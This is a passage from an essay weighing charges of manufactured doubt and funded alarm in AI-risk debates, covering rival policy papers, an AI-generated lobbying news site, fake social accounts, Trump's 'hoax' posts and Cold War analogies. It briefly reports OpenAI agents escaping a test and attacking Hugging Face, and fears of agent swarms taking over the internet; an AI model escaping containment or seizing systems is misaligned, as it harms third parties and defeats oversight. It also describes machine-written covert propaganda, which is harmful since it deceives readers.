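Casper and colleagues close with a remark by S. J. Green, who had led research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign before he broke with the company. Green called a demand for scientific proof "usually the first reaction of the guilty". His experience gives the remark weight, but innocent people also ask for proof when accused, so the demand doesn't distinguish them from the guilty.

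The two groups are closer than the word "pitfalls" suggests. Casper and colleagues accept uncertainty as a reason to delay the most restrictive rules, roughly the ones Bommasani, Li and colleagues call highly committal. Bommasani, Li and colleagues support incident reporting, monitoring and a registry, and want governments to look into transparency requirements, though Casper and colleagues complain that they give regulators no particular role. The two groups also have professional ties. Dawn Song, one of the seventeen, had already co-written a paper on managing extreme AI risks with Hinton, Bengio and Krueger, and Casper and colleagues thank both her and Bommasani for discussions.

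They would probably still disagree about particular bills, because few bills contain only one kind of rule. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required precautions as well as paperwork, and when Governor Newsom vetoed it, he said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Even the list of fifteen includes a measure that would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. A company that expected to lose lawsuits as a result could reasonably say the measure was more than paperwork.

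Casper and colleagues have a good answer to the worry that disclosure leads to tougher regulation later. They write that if it does, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information. They say less about cost. They call the downside of registration practically negligible, which seems right for registration but is harder to believe of outside audits.

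Legislators have since moved towards rules that produce evidence. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act require safety plans and incident reports, both of which are on the list of fifteen. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that by June 2026 OpenAI was suggesting these two laws, along with a strong Illinois bill, as a possible standard for federal legislation. A company that wanted its product's dangers to remain unproven would have little reason to support laws that might help to prove them, unless it expected stricter laws otherwise.

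### Three quotations and five affiliations

Casper and colleagues also quiz their readers on three statements with the topics blacked out, asking which came from defenders of tobacco or fossil fuels and which from the debate on AI.

Some objections to acting on tobacco, global warming and AI sound alike. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In a 1990 paper, Fred Singer, a physicist who appears in *Merchants of Doubt*, called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In a 2024 letter about Senate Bill 1047, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Newsom that the risks of AI might justify the precaution, "but current evidence suggests otherwise".

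To make the quiz difficult, however, Casper and colleagues had to remove the subject of each statement, and whether the statement was reasonable depends on the subject. A doctor who told Congress in 1965 that the evidence did not justify banning coffee might have used the same words as the tobacco witness, and would have been right. By then the US Surgeon General had concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Singer's case is less clear, because in 1990 scientists had not yet detected human-caused warming in the temperature record. In 2024 nobody had a finding comparable to the Surgeon General's that advanced AI would cause mass casualties.

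The quiz does show that a reasonable tone proves nothing, since the tobacco witness also sounded reasonable. Earlier in their paper, Casper and colleagues warn readers not to jump to conclusions about the "evidence-based" camp from quotes taken out of context, and that warning also applies to anyone taking the quiz.

Their complaint about conflicts of interest is more concrete. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and a company called :probabl. A note added to the article in October 2024 acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the authors or the affiliations.

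Casper and colleagues are right that the authors should have disclosed these ties. A legislator who reads advice from university professors about regulating AI companies would want to know that some of them helped found one. But calling the ties "conveniently hidden" suggests a motive that the omission alone can't establish.

The ties also don't refute the argument. Without the five, the other twelve would still have been making the same case for matching the evidence to the cost of the rule, and readers could assess it for themselves. Financial interests matter more when readers have to take someone's word. For example, a founder's statement that her company's tests had found no marginal risk would deserve suspicion, since outsiders could not easily check it.

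These ties also do not look much like Seitz's work for R. J. Reynolds, because the seventeen were writing about their own field and include some of its leading researchers. It would be hard to find a large group of people like them in which nobody had worked for or started a technology company.

### A news site without reporters

The 2026 investigations looked at political operatives and found more. In April a man calling himself Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin of the AI safety group Encode AI, asking for comment on an article about an AI bill in Tennessee. He said he was a reporter for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. He had already written the headline, his questions were loaded, and he would only conduct the interview in writing.

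Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston, who, according to Tom's Hardware, is the executive director of the Midas Project, an AI safety nonprofit. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) explains that the Midas Project investigates AI companies and runs Model Republic, which published Johnston's findings. Johnston therefore has a side in the dispute, and he says the same political network had targeted him personally with an anonymous account.

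For *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston (2026) ran all 94 articles on the news site Acutus through a program that detects AI-written text. It classified 69 percent as entirely AI-generated and another 28 percent as partly so. Such programs make mistakes, but the site's own code supported the result. It contained a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a field for questions for an "AI interviewer" to ask. An automated reviewer had marked 42 of the articles as needing revision, and the site had published them anyway. A Harvard professor who gave Acutus his views on hiring thought he was talking to independent journalists.

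Only about 15 percent of the articles were about AI. Those articles criticised Anthropic and states that regulated AI, and one pursued the business clients of an AI safety podcaster. The rest covered subjects such as drug prices, cryptocurrency and Senate races, often in ways that suited a particular industry or candidate. Johnston thought the mixture looked like a public relations firm's client list. He suspected Novus Public Affairs, whose president was one of the very few people to share the site's articles on X. Novus listed the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future.

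That is a long chain of inference, and the news site Futurism wrote that it was "not a smoking gun". In a statement quoted by Obsolete, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, Leading the Future said it had not known of the site, but "it appears that a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge." It said it had ended its relationship with the vendor. So somebody working for the network did use Acutus, but the statement does not support Johnston's headline, which said that "OpenAI's super PAC" appeared to be funding the site, or show who ordered the articles about AI.

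Acutus can't have changed many minds directly, because Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to it. But the site gave AI companies' web crawlers broad permission to read its pages and included a file meant for language models, so chatbots could have repeated its articles to people who never visited it. Johnston did not show that this happened.

### Anonymous accounts and paid influencers

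In May the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies, one of which had approached her, were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video on behalf of Build American AI. The videos were supposed to present China's progress in AI as a serious threat to Americans, so the campaign was manufacturing alarm about AI more than doubt about its risks.

Lorenz and the Midas Project then connected Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of those people and posted violent images, including one of an assault rifle, presumably to suggest that people who fear AI are dangerous.

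The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, says in its newsletter *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* that almost the only people promoting the content were close to Leading the Future. It names Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, and Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive. If that is accurate, the accounts had well-connected readers but probably few others.

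According to Transformer, Build American AI admitted within days that an outside contractor was behind several of the accounts. It was the second time in about two months that the network had attributed deceptive work to a contractor. Its leaders may not have known what their contractors were doing, but such denials are hard to assess from outside because an organisation that buys publicity this way can benefit from its contractors' tactics and disown them afterwards.

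Accounts of OpenAI's connection to these groups also conflict. On 1 June OpenAI said that it did not direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations, and that political groups should not use fake grassroots campaigns. A month earlier, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had told Transformer that he had four funders and that "OpenAI is just one of them." Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither it nor Greg and Anna Brockman had donated to Build American AI.

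Leamer may have been thinking of the Brockmans' personal gifts to Leading the Future, which gave money to his group. Both sides could then be telling the truth in a narrow sense. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, says he advised Leading the Future when it was starting but is not involved now.

### Ten thousand posts

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September set off the largest wave of hostility towards AI safety advocates so far. Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) tries to trace where it came from. With the help of AI tools, he searched X for particular keywords, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts that were spreading the message. He then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Among them were these four:

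- Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, is a "doomer cult".
- AI safety is a project of the "woke left".
- The evaluation group METR deserves distrust.
- Existing liability law makes new AI regulation unnecessary.

All nine had been around for some time, but each rose sharply after Coxon's posts. Johnston attributes much of the activity to accounts connected with the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. These accounts included Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz, the technology podcast All-In, and Alliance for the Future, an anti-regulation group that does not name its donors. President Trump also wrote a post calling fears of AI "taking over the World" a hoax.

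Johnston also found critics with no known ties to the industry. They included the technology commentator Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger. Others, such as Jim Stewartson, are on the left and regard the fears as industry hype. Johnston grants that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

Johnston's analysis is good evidence that people with a stake in AI helped spread the backlash, but weaker evidence that they coordinated. Coxon's posts had 173 million views by late September, and almost any group with opinions about AI would have reacted to them in the same week without being told to. Johnston also started from accounts that were spreading the message, so his figures can't show how much of the public's scepticism the industry caused. A matching count of posts by safety organisations and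 their supporters, who were presumably also active that week, would have been a useful comparison.

Some of the activity was plain lobbying. Andreessen Horowitz has long opposed state AI laws, and readers who see its name on a post can allow for its interests. The fake accounts in June were worse because they hid who was speaking. The argument about liability law is more a policy position than an attack on anyone.

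The other three attacks listed above give the public reasons to distrust the people who warn about AI, but none disputes an experiment or offers a different account of how AI models behave. The tobacco industry attacked its critics too, but it also paid for research and trained its staff to argue about statistics. A campaign about motives is cheaper and doesn't need scientists. It may also suit this dispute better, because there is no settled finding about AI catastrophe for a rival study to challenge.

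### What would prove it

The case against the tobacco companies was so strong because internal documents showed that they knew about a danger they denied, and financial records showed what they had paid scientists to help defend them. The equivalent for AI would be a memo in which executives who believed in a serious risk planned to make the public doubt it, or a contract paying a researcher to reach a reassuring conclusion.

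No finding about Acutus, the influencers or the anonymous accounts is of either kind. The findings reveal hidden sponsors and fake identities, which are reasons to distrust the network's publicity, but those involved were consultants and marketing firms. Leamer's text message is the closest thing to an internal document, and it is about who paid for the campaign, not what anybody believed about AI.

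Coxon's claim that executives are more frightened in private than in public comes closer to supporting the charge, but it is one former employee's account, and these executives already say that AI could be catastrophic. Abdalla and Abdalla's figures on company funding are not evidence that companies paid for researchers' conclusions, and LeCun had doubts about AI risk before his company existed.

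The lack of documents doesn't show that the AI industry is innocent, since tobacco companies also kept their files secret for decades. If governments adopted the measures that Casper and colleagues propose, AI companies would have to record their risk assessments and show them to regulators. Investigators could then compare what a company believed about its models with what it told the public.

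## The charge that warnings of catastrophe are a funded industry

Some critics say that people warn of an AI catastrophe because somebody gains from the fear. This charge comes from both the left and the right, and the critics disagree about who gains. Some accuse AI companies of using the warnings to advertise their own power or seeking favourable rules. Others accuse a network of wealthy donors of building a field of worried experts. Some also complain that talk of extinction keeps attention away from harms that AI is already causing, an objection that doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

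### Fear as a sales pitch

In spring 2023 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has written a book about the backlash against technology companies, collected Sam Altman's more frightening remarks about AI. Her Techdirt article, *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, calls them "AI Panic Marketing". She borrows a journalist's point that critics helped Facebook's sales pitch when they said the site let propagandists swing elections, because advertisers would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. Likewise, an investor who hears that a company's software might end the world may conclude that the software is valuable.

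Kayser-Bril (2026) compares the AI industry with tobacco in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. Cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer bad findings by asking for more research, a tactic other industries copied. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by talking up a future danger. Even the nuclear industry, he points out, always played down the catastrophes its reactors might cause. He doubts that AI executives agreed on this in secret and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked.

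Fear might also bring a company favourable rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. A newer version of the charge concerns competition from Chinese companies, whose models do many of the same things as American ones at a fraction of the price. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, quotes the venture capitalist Roger McNamee, who thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are in "panic mode" and want the government to ban open-source competitors in the name of safety. Legum adds that nothing suggests Anthropic has slowed its own work.

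If alarm sold AI, one would expect most people who sell AI to spread it. A journalist who covers the industry found in December 2024 that although nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, Elon Musk was the only current head of a large technology company who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had said the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped". Mark Zuckerberg evidently thought alarm was bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

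This reply works better for Amazon and Facebook than for OpenAI, which had no product in 2015 and needed to attract staff and donors. That year Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023 he was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct. The journalist attributes such changes to executives growing quieter as investors, lawyers and regulators watch them more closely. A cynic could answer that Altman used the fear while it was useful and then dropped it. Neither explanation would have led anyone to expect Altman to endorse a slowdown in September 2026, when he had far more revenue to lose.

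Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all the corporate explanations "clearly false". Scott Alexander is a blogger who helped write a well-known scenario of AI catastrophe, so he has a side too. He says experts outside the companies are just as worried, and cites the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, in which more than half of 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. He also lists people who risked or gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to leave the company.

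Alexander overstates one point when he writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton had worked at Google for a decade, but he left before he began his campaign, which is what matters here.

The marketing explanation fits Dario Amodei's past less well. On 27 October 2013, two years before OpenAI existed, Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. He had no job in the technology industry at the time. The transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped to get companies to cooperate. Page Hedley, an adviser he hired that year, suggested a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Amodei's call in September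 2026 for labs to slow down together is close to what he wanted nine years earlier, when he had no company of his own to promote.

So Amodei almost certainly didn't invent the fear to sell Anthropic's models, but he could still use a sincere fear to sell them.

The effect on share prices is unclear. Stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay, because slower development would mean less demand for chips and data centres. Altman had just called off OpenAI's plan to go public this year, citing the turmoil over safety. But Anthropic's record share sale in November suggests that two months of headlines about extinction hadn't frightened investors much. Companies can also promote the power of AI without the danger, which is surely easier to sell. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes how SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company, went public in June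 with a pitch that relied heavily on superintelligence arriving soon and solving humanity's problems.

The regulatory argument depends on which rules a company asks for. Several labs fought binding rules in California while their leaders warned of catastrophe, which doesn't fit well with the claim that they warn in order to get rules. McNamee's theory would be much more credible if Anthropic or OpenAI backed a law that banned open models and spared their own. The limits on the pace of progress that Amodei proposed in September could hurt cheap rivals, depending on who wrote them, but McNamee was guessing about the intention.

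### A movement with donors

Weiss-Blatt is harsher about campaigners than about Altman, who at least had a product. She argues that for people such as Yudkowsky "AI panic is their product", as well as their career and income. In her account, a few rich people, many of them connected with effective altruism, funded the institutes that produced the experts journalists now quote.

A small number of donors do fund warnings of AI catastrophe. Weiss-Blatt reports that Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and that his foundation supplied €3.5 million of the institute's €4 million budget for 2021. Coefficient Giving has dominated safety funding since then, with even larger sums.

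Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes the donors as part of a larger system. The foundation campaigns against what it regards as internet censorship. In its account, AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming results, and philanthropists subsidise the journalists who write about them. The resulting fear increases demand for the same evaluators. The foundation also objects that investors in the labs support the organisations that assess them. This objection has merit, because Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, Dustin Moskovitz took part in it, and both are among the main donors to AI safety.

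Other writers have looked into this network. The editor Josh Marshall notes in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* that rationalists and effective altruists are everywhere among both the people building AI and those warning about it. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a software engineer's long history of the rationalist community, describes abusive experiments and an attraction to autocracy, and argues that this past matters now that the community's former members are asking for public trust.

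The donor-network account fits some of Alexander's evidence better than the marketing account does. The transcript of Amodei discussing extinction with Yudkowsky in 2013 rules out the charge that he made up a story to sell a product, but it also places him in the circle that these critics blame. Someone who gives up shares to join a safety nonprofit has likewise shown that he isn't greedy, but he is still part of the network.

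The age of the worry counts against the idea that donors created it. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better ones, and would be the last invention humanity needed to make if it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Effective altruism didn't get its name until 2011. Many worried people also never depended on the movement. Hinton and Bengio were famous for other work long before they took up the cause, and the AI Impacts respondents who had barely thought about the subject still gave a median of 5 percent.

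Much of the foundation's case concerns people's backgrounds and political views. It notes that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders. It gives several paragraphs to Aviv Ovadya, who advised OpenAI on a grant programme in 2023 and had earlier suggested ways for Facebook to limit Donald Trump's posts, such as a seven-day delay. Ovadya's views on Facebook have no bearing on whether OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. OpenAI reported that escape itself, and the victim was another company, Hugging Face. A reader who fears political bias might still reasonably not want Ovadya to decide what chatbots may say.

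Donors have probably had a large effect on how many people study catastrophic risk and how often the public hears from them. That is a good reason to support researchers who have other funding. The donors' influence would amount to deception only if they or their grantees didn't believe the warnings, and none of these critics has produced any evidence of that.

### Attention and present harms

The complaint about distraction can be right even if every warning is sincere. Legislators have limited time, and attention to hypothetical machines leaves less of it for algorithms that wrongly deny people benefits. AlgorithmWatch argues in a position paper that a real possibility of extinction "dwarfs the significance of all other problems", so those who believe in it will direct money accordingly. It cites OpenAI's grants for research on controlling superhuman AI as an example.

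In Kayser-Bril's account, Musk and others signed a letter in March 2023 asking for a pause in training the most powerful models. None of the executives who signed it paused, and Musk started an AI company that year. Kayser-Bril suspects the letter was really meant to make current problems look small while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act. He recalls that Musk had promoted the "hyperloop", a theoretical transport system, to block a high-speed railway in California. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the labs' statement about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

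Some of this history needs correcting. A White House report from October 2016 described machines that might escape human control and leave people extinct, contrary to Kayser-Bril's claim that official documents from before 2023, such as American ones from 2016, never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. The report did advise that the concern should have little effect on current policy. The EU also passed the AI Act in 2024 with its rules on discrimination and other present harms intact, and with extra duties for the makers of the most capable models. The Commission did not propose delaying and loosening parts of the act until November 2025, more than two years after von der Leyen's speech.

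Researchers have tried to measure whether the distraction happens. An AI governance researcher, who leans towards the worried camp, looked in late 2023 at what had changed since extinction became news that spring:

- **Policy:** President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. At Britain's AI summit, however, three of the four discussions of risk were on subjects related to extinction.
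- **Searches:** Interest in most present harms, and in the people who campaign on them, held steady or grew on Google. In a statistical model, more searches about existential risk went with somewhat fewer about copyright and more about the Algorithmic Justice League, which works on bias. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero.
- **Money:** The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021.

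The researcher admits that these tests are weak. ChatGPT had increased interest in everything about AI at the same time, and present harms might have gained even more attention without the talk of extinction.

In an experiment published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, showed 10,800 people different news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. So among the public, worry about catastrophe doesn't seem to displace worry about immediate harms. But a parliamentary committee can hold only a fixed number of hearings, and nobody has run the equivalent test on legislators.

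### The president and the hoax

Sacks had been calling AI safety the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Sacks and OpenAI's Jason Kwon both suggested in October 2025 that some advocates were serving themselves or hidden billionaires. After Coxon's resignation in September 2026, Sacks and his co-hosts on the podcast All-In proposed that the uproar was a coordinated psychological operation, or "psyop". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that they linked it to the coming election and the threat from open-source AI.

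Trump took up the theme on 14 September in six social media posts. He wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" and dismissed the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world as a hoax wilder than "the Global Warming Scam" (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). He said that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China, and that the one guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that day he told a conference of technology investors by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over."

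Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He meant to criticize the executives' business sense, but his point is a fairly good argument against his own adviser. Sacks says Anthropic wants regulation because it would profit, and Anthropic would not profit from rules that bankrupted it.

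Other parts of the government joined in. On 16 September an account linked to the Department of War posted that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". *P(doom)*, a student newspaper column by Mathur (2026), describes the picture of Trump posted with it. Johnston notes that the White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports that on 21 September Trump was still dismissing the danger of robots and blaming "the same people" for an earlier false alarm.

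During these months the same administration was building a system to check AI models for danger. An executive order in June asked companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them, and officials finished the detailed framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. They didn't publish it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to see it and received 132 pages of records. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says the records revealed it only "very partly". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The government had also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and on 14 September Trump boasted that he had stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

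On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of several AI companies. The signatories included Amodei, whom he had mocked two weeks earlier for pretending to be a "perfect little angel", and Jensen Huang, who puts the chance of an AI doomsday at zero. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he also said the companies would be "policing each other".

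In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the federal centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That raised doubts about whether the centre could reach conclusions the president disliked.

Trump's words and his administration's actions conflict less than they seem to. A government can test AI models because they might help hackers and still regard a robot takeover as fantasy. But it can't easily call the people asking for outside checks conspirators and then sign an accord that requires outside auditors.

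### What climate scientists heard

Trump's comparison with global warming has a long history. Climate contrarians also said scientists raised the alarm for money and politics, and the Marshall Institute's founders were among those who attacked the scientists' integrity. In June 1996 Frederick Seitz wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that he had never seen a more disturbing corruption of peer review than in the IPCC's latest report. He claimed that IPCC scientists had changed a chapter after the review to deceive policymakers. They replied that they had made the changes to answer reviewers' comments, as the IPCC's rules required. In 2003 Senator James Inhofe suggested that human-caused warming might be the "greatest hoax ever perpetrated on the American people".

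The accusation that government grants drove the IPCC's findings on warming failed because people with the opposite interests got the same results. Exxon's own scientists had forecast warming quite accurately since the late 1970s. Richard Muller, a Berkeley physicist who distrusted the temperature records, rebuilt them with a team funded partly by a foundation of the oil billionaire Charles Koch. In 2012 he announced that the warming was real and that humans were almost entirely the cause.

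This history shows that a president or a senator can call an accurate warning a hoax. People who worry about AI sometimes cite it as vindication, but plenty of other warnings have been exaggerated, and their critics also talked about motives. Climate scientists won because of their measurements, and the insults against them added nothing to the evidence.

For AI, this kind of confirmation exists only for the narrower claims. Hugging Face, for example, had no reason to help OpenAI advertise when its systems came under attack. There is no record of AI catastrophes to rebuild as Muller rebuilt the temperature record, so money remains a possible explanation for confident forecasts in both directions.

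### From motive to falsehood

Accusations of manufactured doubt and of funded alarm have different targets but rely on the same reasoning. In each case, the accuser finds someone who profits from a claim and concludes that the claim is false.

| | Manufactured doubt | Funded alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Who is said to gain | Companies and investors who want few rules | Labs that want attention or protection from rivals, and campaigners who need donations |
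| Best evidence | Hidden sponsors, fake accounts and a large campaign against stricter laws | A field that depends heavily on a few donors, some of whom own shares in the labs |
| What the money can't explain | Sceptical academics from before the industry had anything to defend | Turing, Good, and worried researchers outside the movement |
| What would prove it | A plan to deny a danger that the planners believed in | A plan to exaggerate a danger that the planners thought small |

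An example shows what is wrong with the conclusion. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some danger is real. An honest expert would warn about it 90 percent of the time if it is real and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. This expert's warning raises the odds ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1, so the reader should now think the chance is 50 percent. A paid campaigner would warn 90 percent of the time in either case. That warning leaves the odds unchanged, so the reader should still think the chance is 10 percent.

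Many readers go further and lower their estimate to 1 or 2 percent because the campaigner was paid. That would make sense only if paid campaigners were more likely to give warnings when there was no danger than when there was. Even when a conflict of interest makes testimony worthless, the testimony isn't evidence for the opposite view. The same applies to reassurance. Huang would probably say AI was safe whether or not it was, so his estimate of zero percent shouldn't change a reader's own.

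People overestimate how much giving up money helps a speaker's case. Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and the shares he lost make that easy to believe. Losing them rules out greed as an explanation, but a person can also give up a lot of money for a mistaken belief.

Funding is a fair reason to discount a claim when listeners have to take the speaker's word for it or see only the results the speaker chose. Funding matters much less when rivals can repeat the work. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Some discount is reasonable here, because he bases this partly on how fast AI is improving, which his company can see better than outsiders can, and because his company markets itself as the careful one. If outside evaluators get the access he has proposed, they could check how close such a swarm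 is, and readers would no longer need to guess at his motives.

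## Other scientific disputes that may fit better

The disputes over climate and tobacco, which both camps cite as precedents, are not much like an argument about machines that don't exist yet. Four other disputes each share something with the AI dispute that the climate dispute lacks. In the first, experts argued over whether an unbuilt weapon could work. In the second, scientists warned of a disaster they knew only from models. In the third, worried campaigners opposed both scientists and industry. In the fourth, researchers warned about their own experiments.

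### A missile shield that nobody could test

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the Marshall Institute's first cause, needed software as much as weapons. Computers would have about half an hour, the length of a Soviet missile's flight, to detect an attack, work out where the warheads were going, tell them apart from decoys and direct weapons at them. The institute's founders were the optimists in this dispute. By May 1986, 6,500 academic scientists had pledged not to take money from the programme.

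One of the most damaging critics was an insider. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft, was one of nine experts the Pentagon asked to advise on the computing for $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). He resigned on 28 June 1985. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), the essays he sent with his resignation letter, Parnas wrote that he had never objected to defence research before, but he thought nobody could ever trust this system.

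Parnas's argument starts from the difference between software and a bridge. An engineer who tests a bridge with ten tonnes and then twenty can be fairly sure about fifteen, because small changes in the load have small effects. But a program can pass a million tests and fail on the next input, so programmers make it reliable by using it, finding the faults and fixing them. He described helicopters carrying programmers out to Navy ships, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

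A missile shield would get no such practice. Nobody could test it realistically without a nuclear war, the enemy could change its decoys on the day of the attack, and the battle would end before anyone could correct a mistake. Parnas also rejected the idea of proving mathematically that the software was correct. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and nobody could write an exact description of what the shield's software should do. Programmers have since proved much larger programs correct, but a proof shows only that a program matches its description, and the description may be wrong.

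An unsigned draft reply, *Computing for SDI* (1985), survives in computer files that probably belonged to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". *Computing for SDI* argues that no law of computer science stops a large program from being reliable. Its example is AT&T's telephone-switching software, which was about as long as the missile shield's might be and worked when the company turned it on, without a full test. It also argues that the shield didn't have to be perfect to deter an attack, and accuses the critics of "speaking beyond their competence" to help a political cause. The draft includes suggestions from someone called Jastrow, presumably the Marshall Institute's co-founder.

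The telephone example was weaker than it looked, because a fault in AT&T's switching software blocked much of its long-distance traffic for nine hours in January 1990, even though no enemy was trying to defeat the network. The point about deterrence was better. Parnas wanted software that people could trust with extremely high confidence, which was the right standard for Reagan's promise to make nuclear missiles obsolete, but a general who only wanted to complicate a Soviet attack could have accepted software that was less certain to work.

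Neither side won the argument about software. In 1987 an American Physical Society panel found that the proposed laser and particle-beam weapons would have to improve at least a hundredfold before anyone could seriously consider them. The programme's budget shrank, the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1993 the Clinton administration turned to defences against shorter-range missiles.

Parnas also pointed out that every member of his panel stood to profit if the programme continued. Some people told him they knew the software could not be built but wanted the project to go on because it might pay for good research. If he reported them accurately, their private knowledge conflicted with the public case for the programme, although its supporters were promoting confidence rather than the doubt that tobacco companies had promoted.

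People who fear losing control of AI now make an argument much like the one Parnas made about the shield. They say nobody can safely rehearse controlling a system far more capable than its makers, and if the first attempt fails, there may be no chance to fix it. LeCun's answer, that engineers will improve such systems gradually, resembles the 1985 reply. Another objection in that reply was that the critics were judging software whose requirements were "completely unknown". The design of a superintelligent AI is equally unknown, so sceptics can make the same objection to forecasts of how it will behave.

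### A winter nobody has seen

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published *Nuclear winter* in *Science*. They adapted models of volcanic eruptions to estimate how smoke and dust from a nuclear war would affect the climate. In many of their simulated wars, the smoke circled the Earth within two weeks, daylight fell to a few percent of normal, and land temperatures dropped to between −15 and −25°C. They called the results "necessarily imprecise", but thought that exploding as little as 100 megatons over cities, a fiftieth of the yield in their main scenario, might cause months of freezing weather.

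Sagan (1983) drew a political conclusion in a separate essay, proposing to cut the world's nuclear arsenals to a small percentage of their size. The publicity began before the scientific paper appeared. *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a sceptical article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, quotes one of the people involved, who thought the US invasion of Grenada had helped the story. The military had restricted coverage of the invasion, and reporters came home needing something else to write about.

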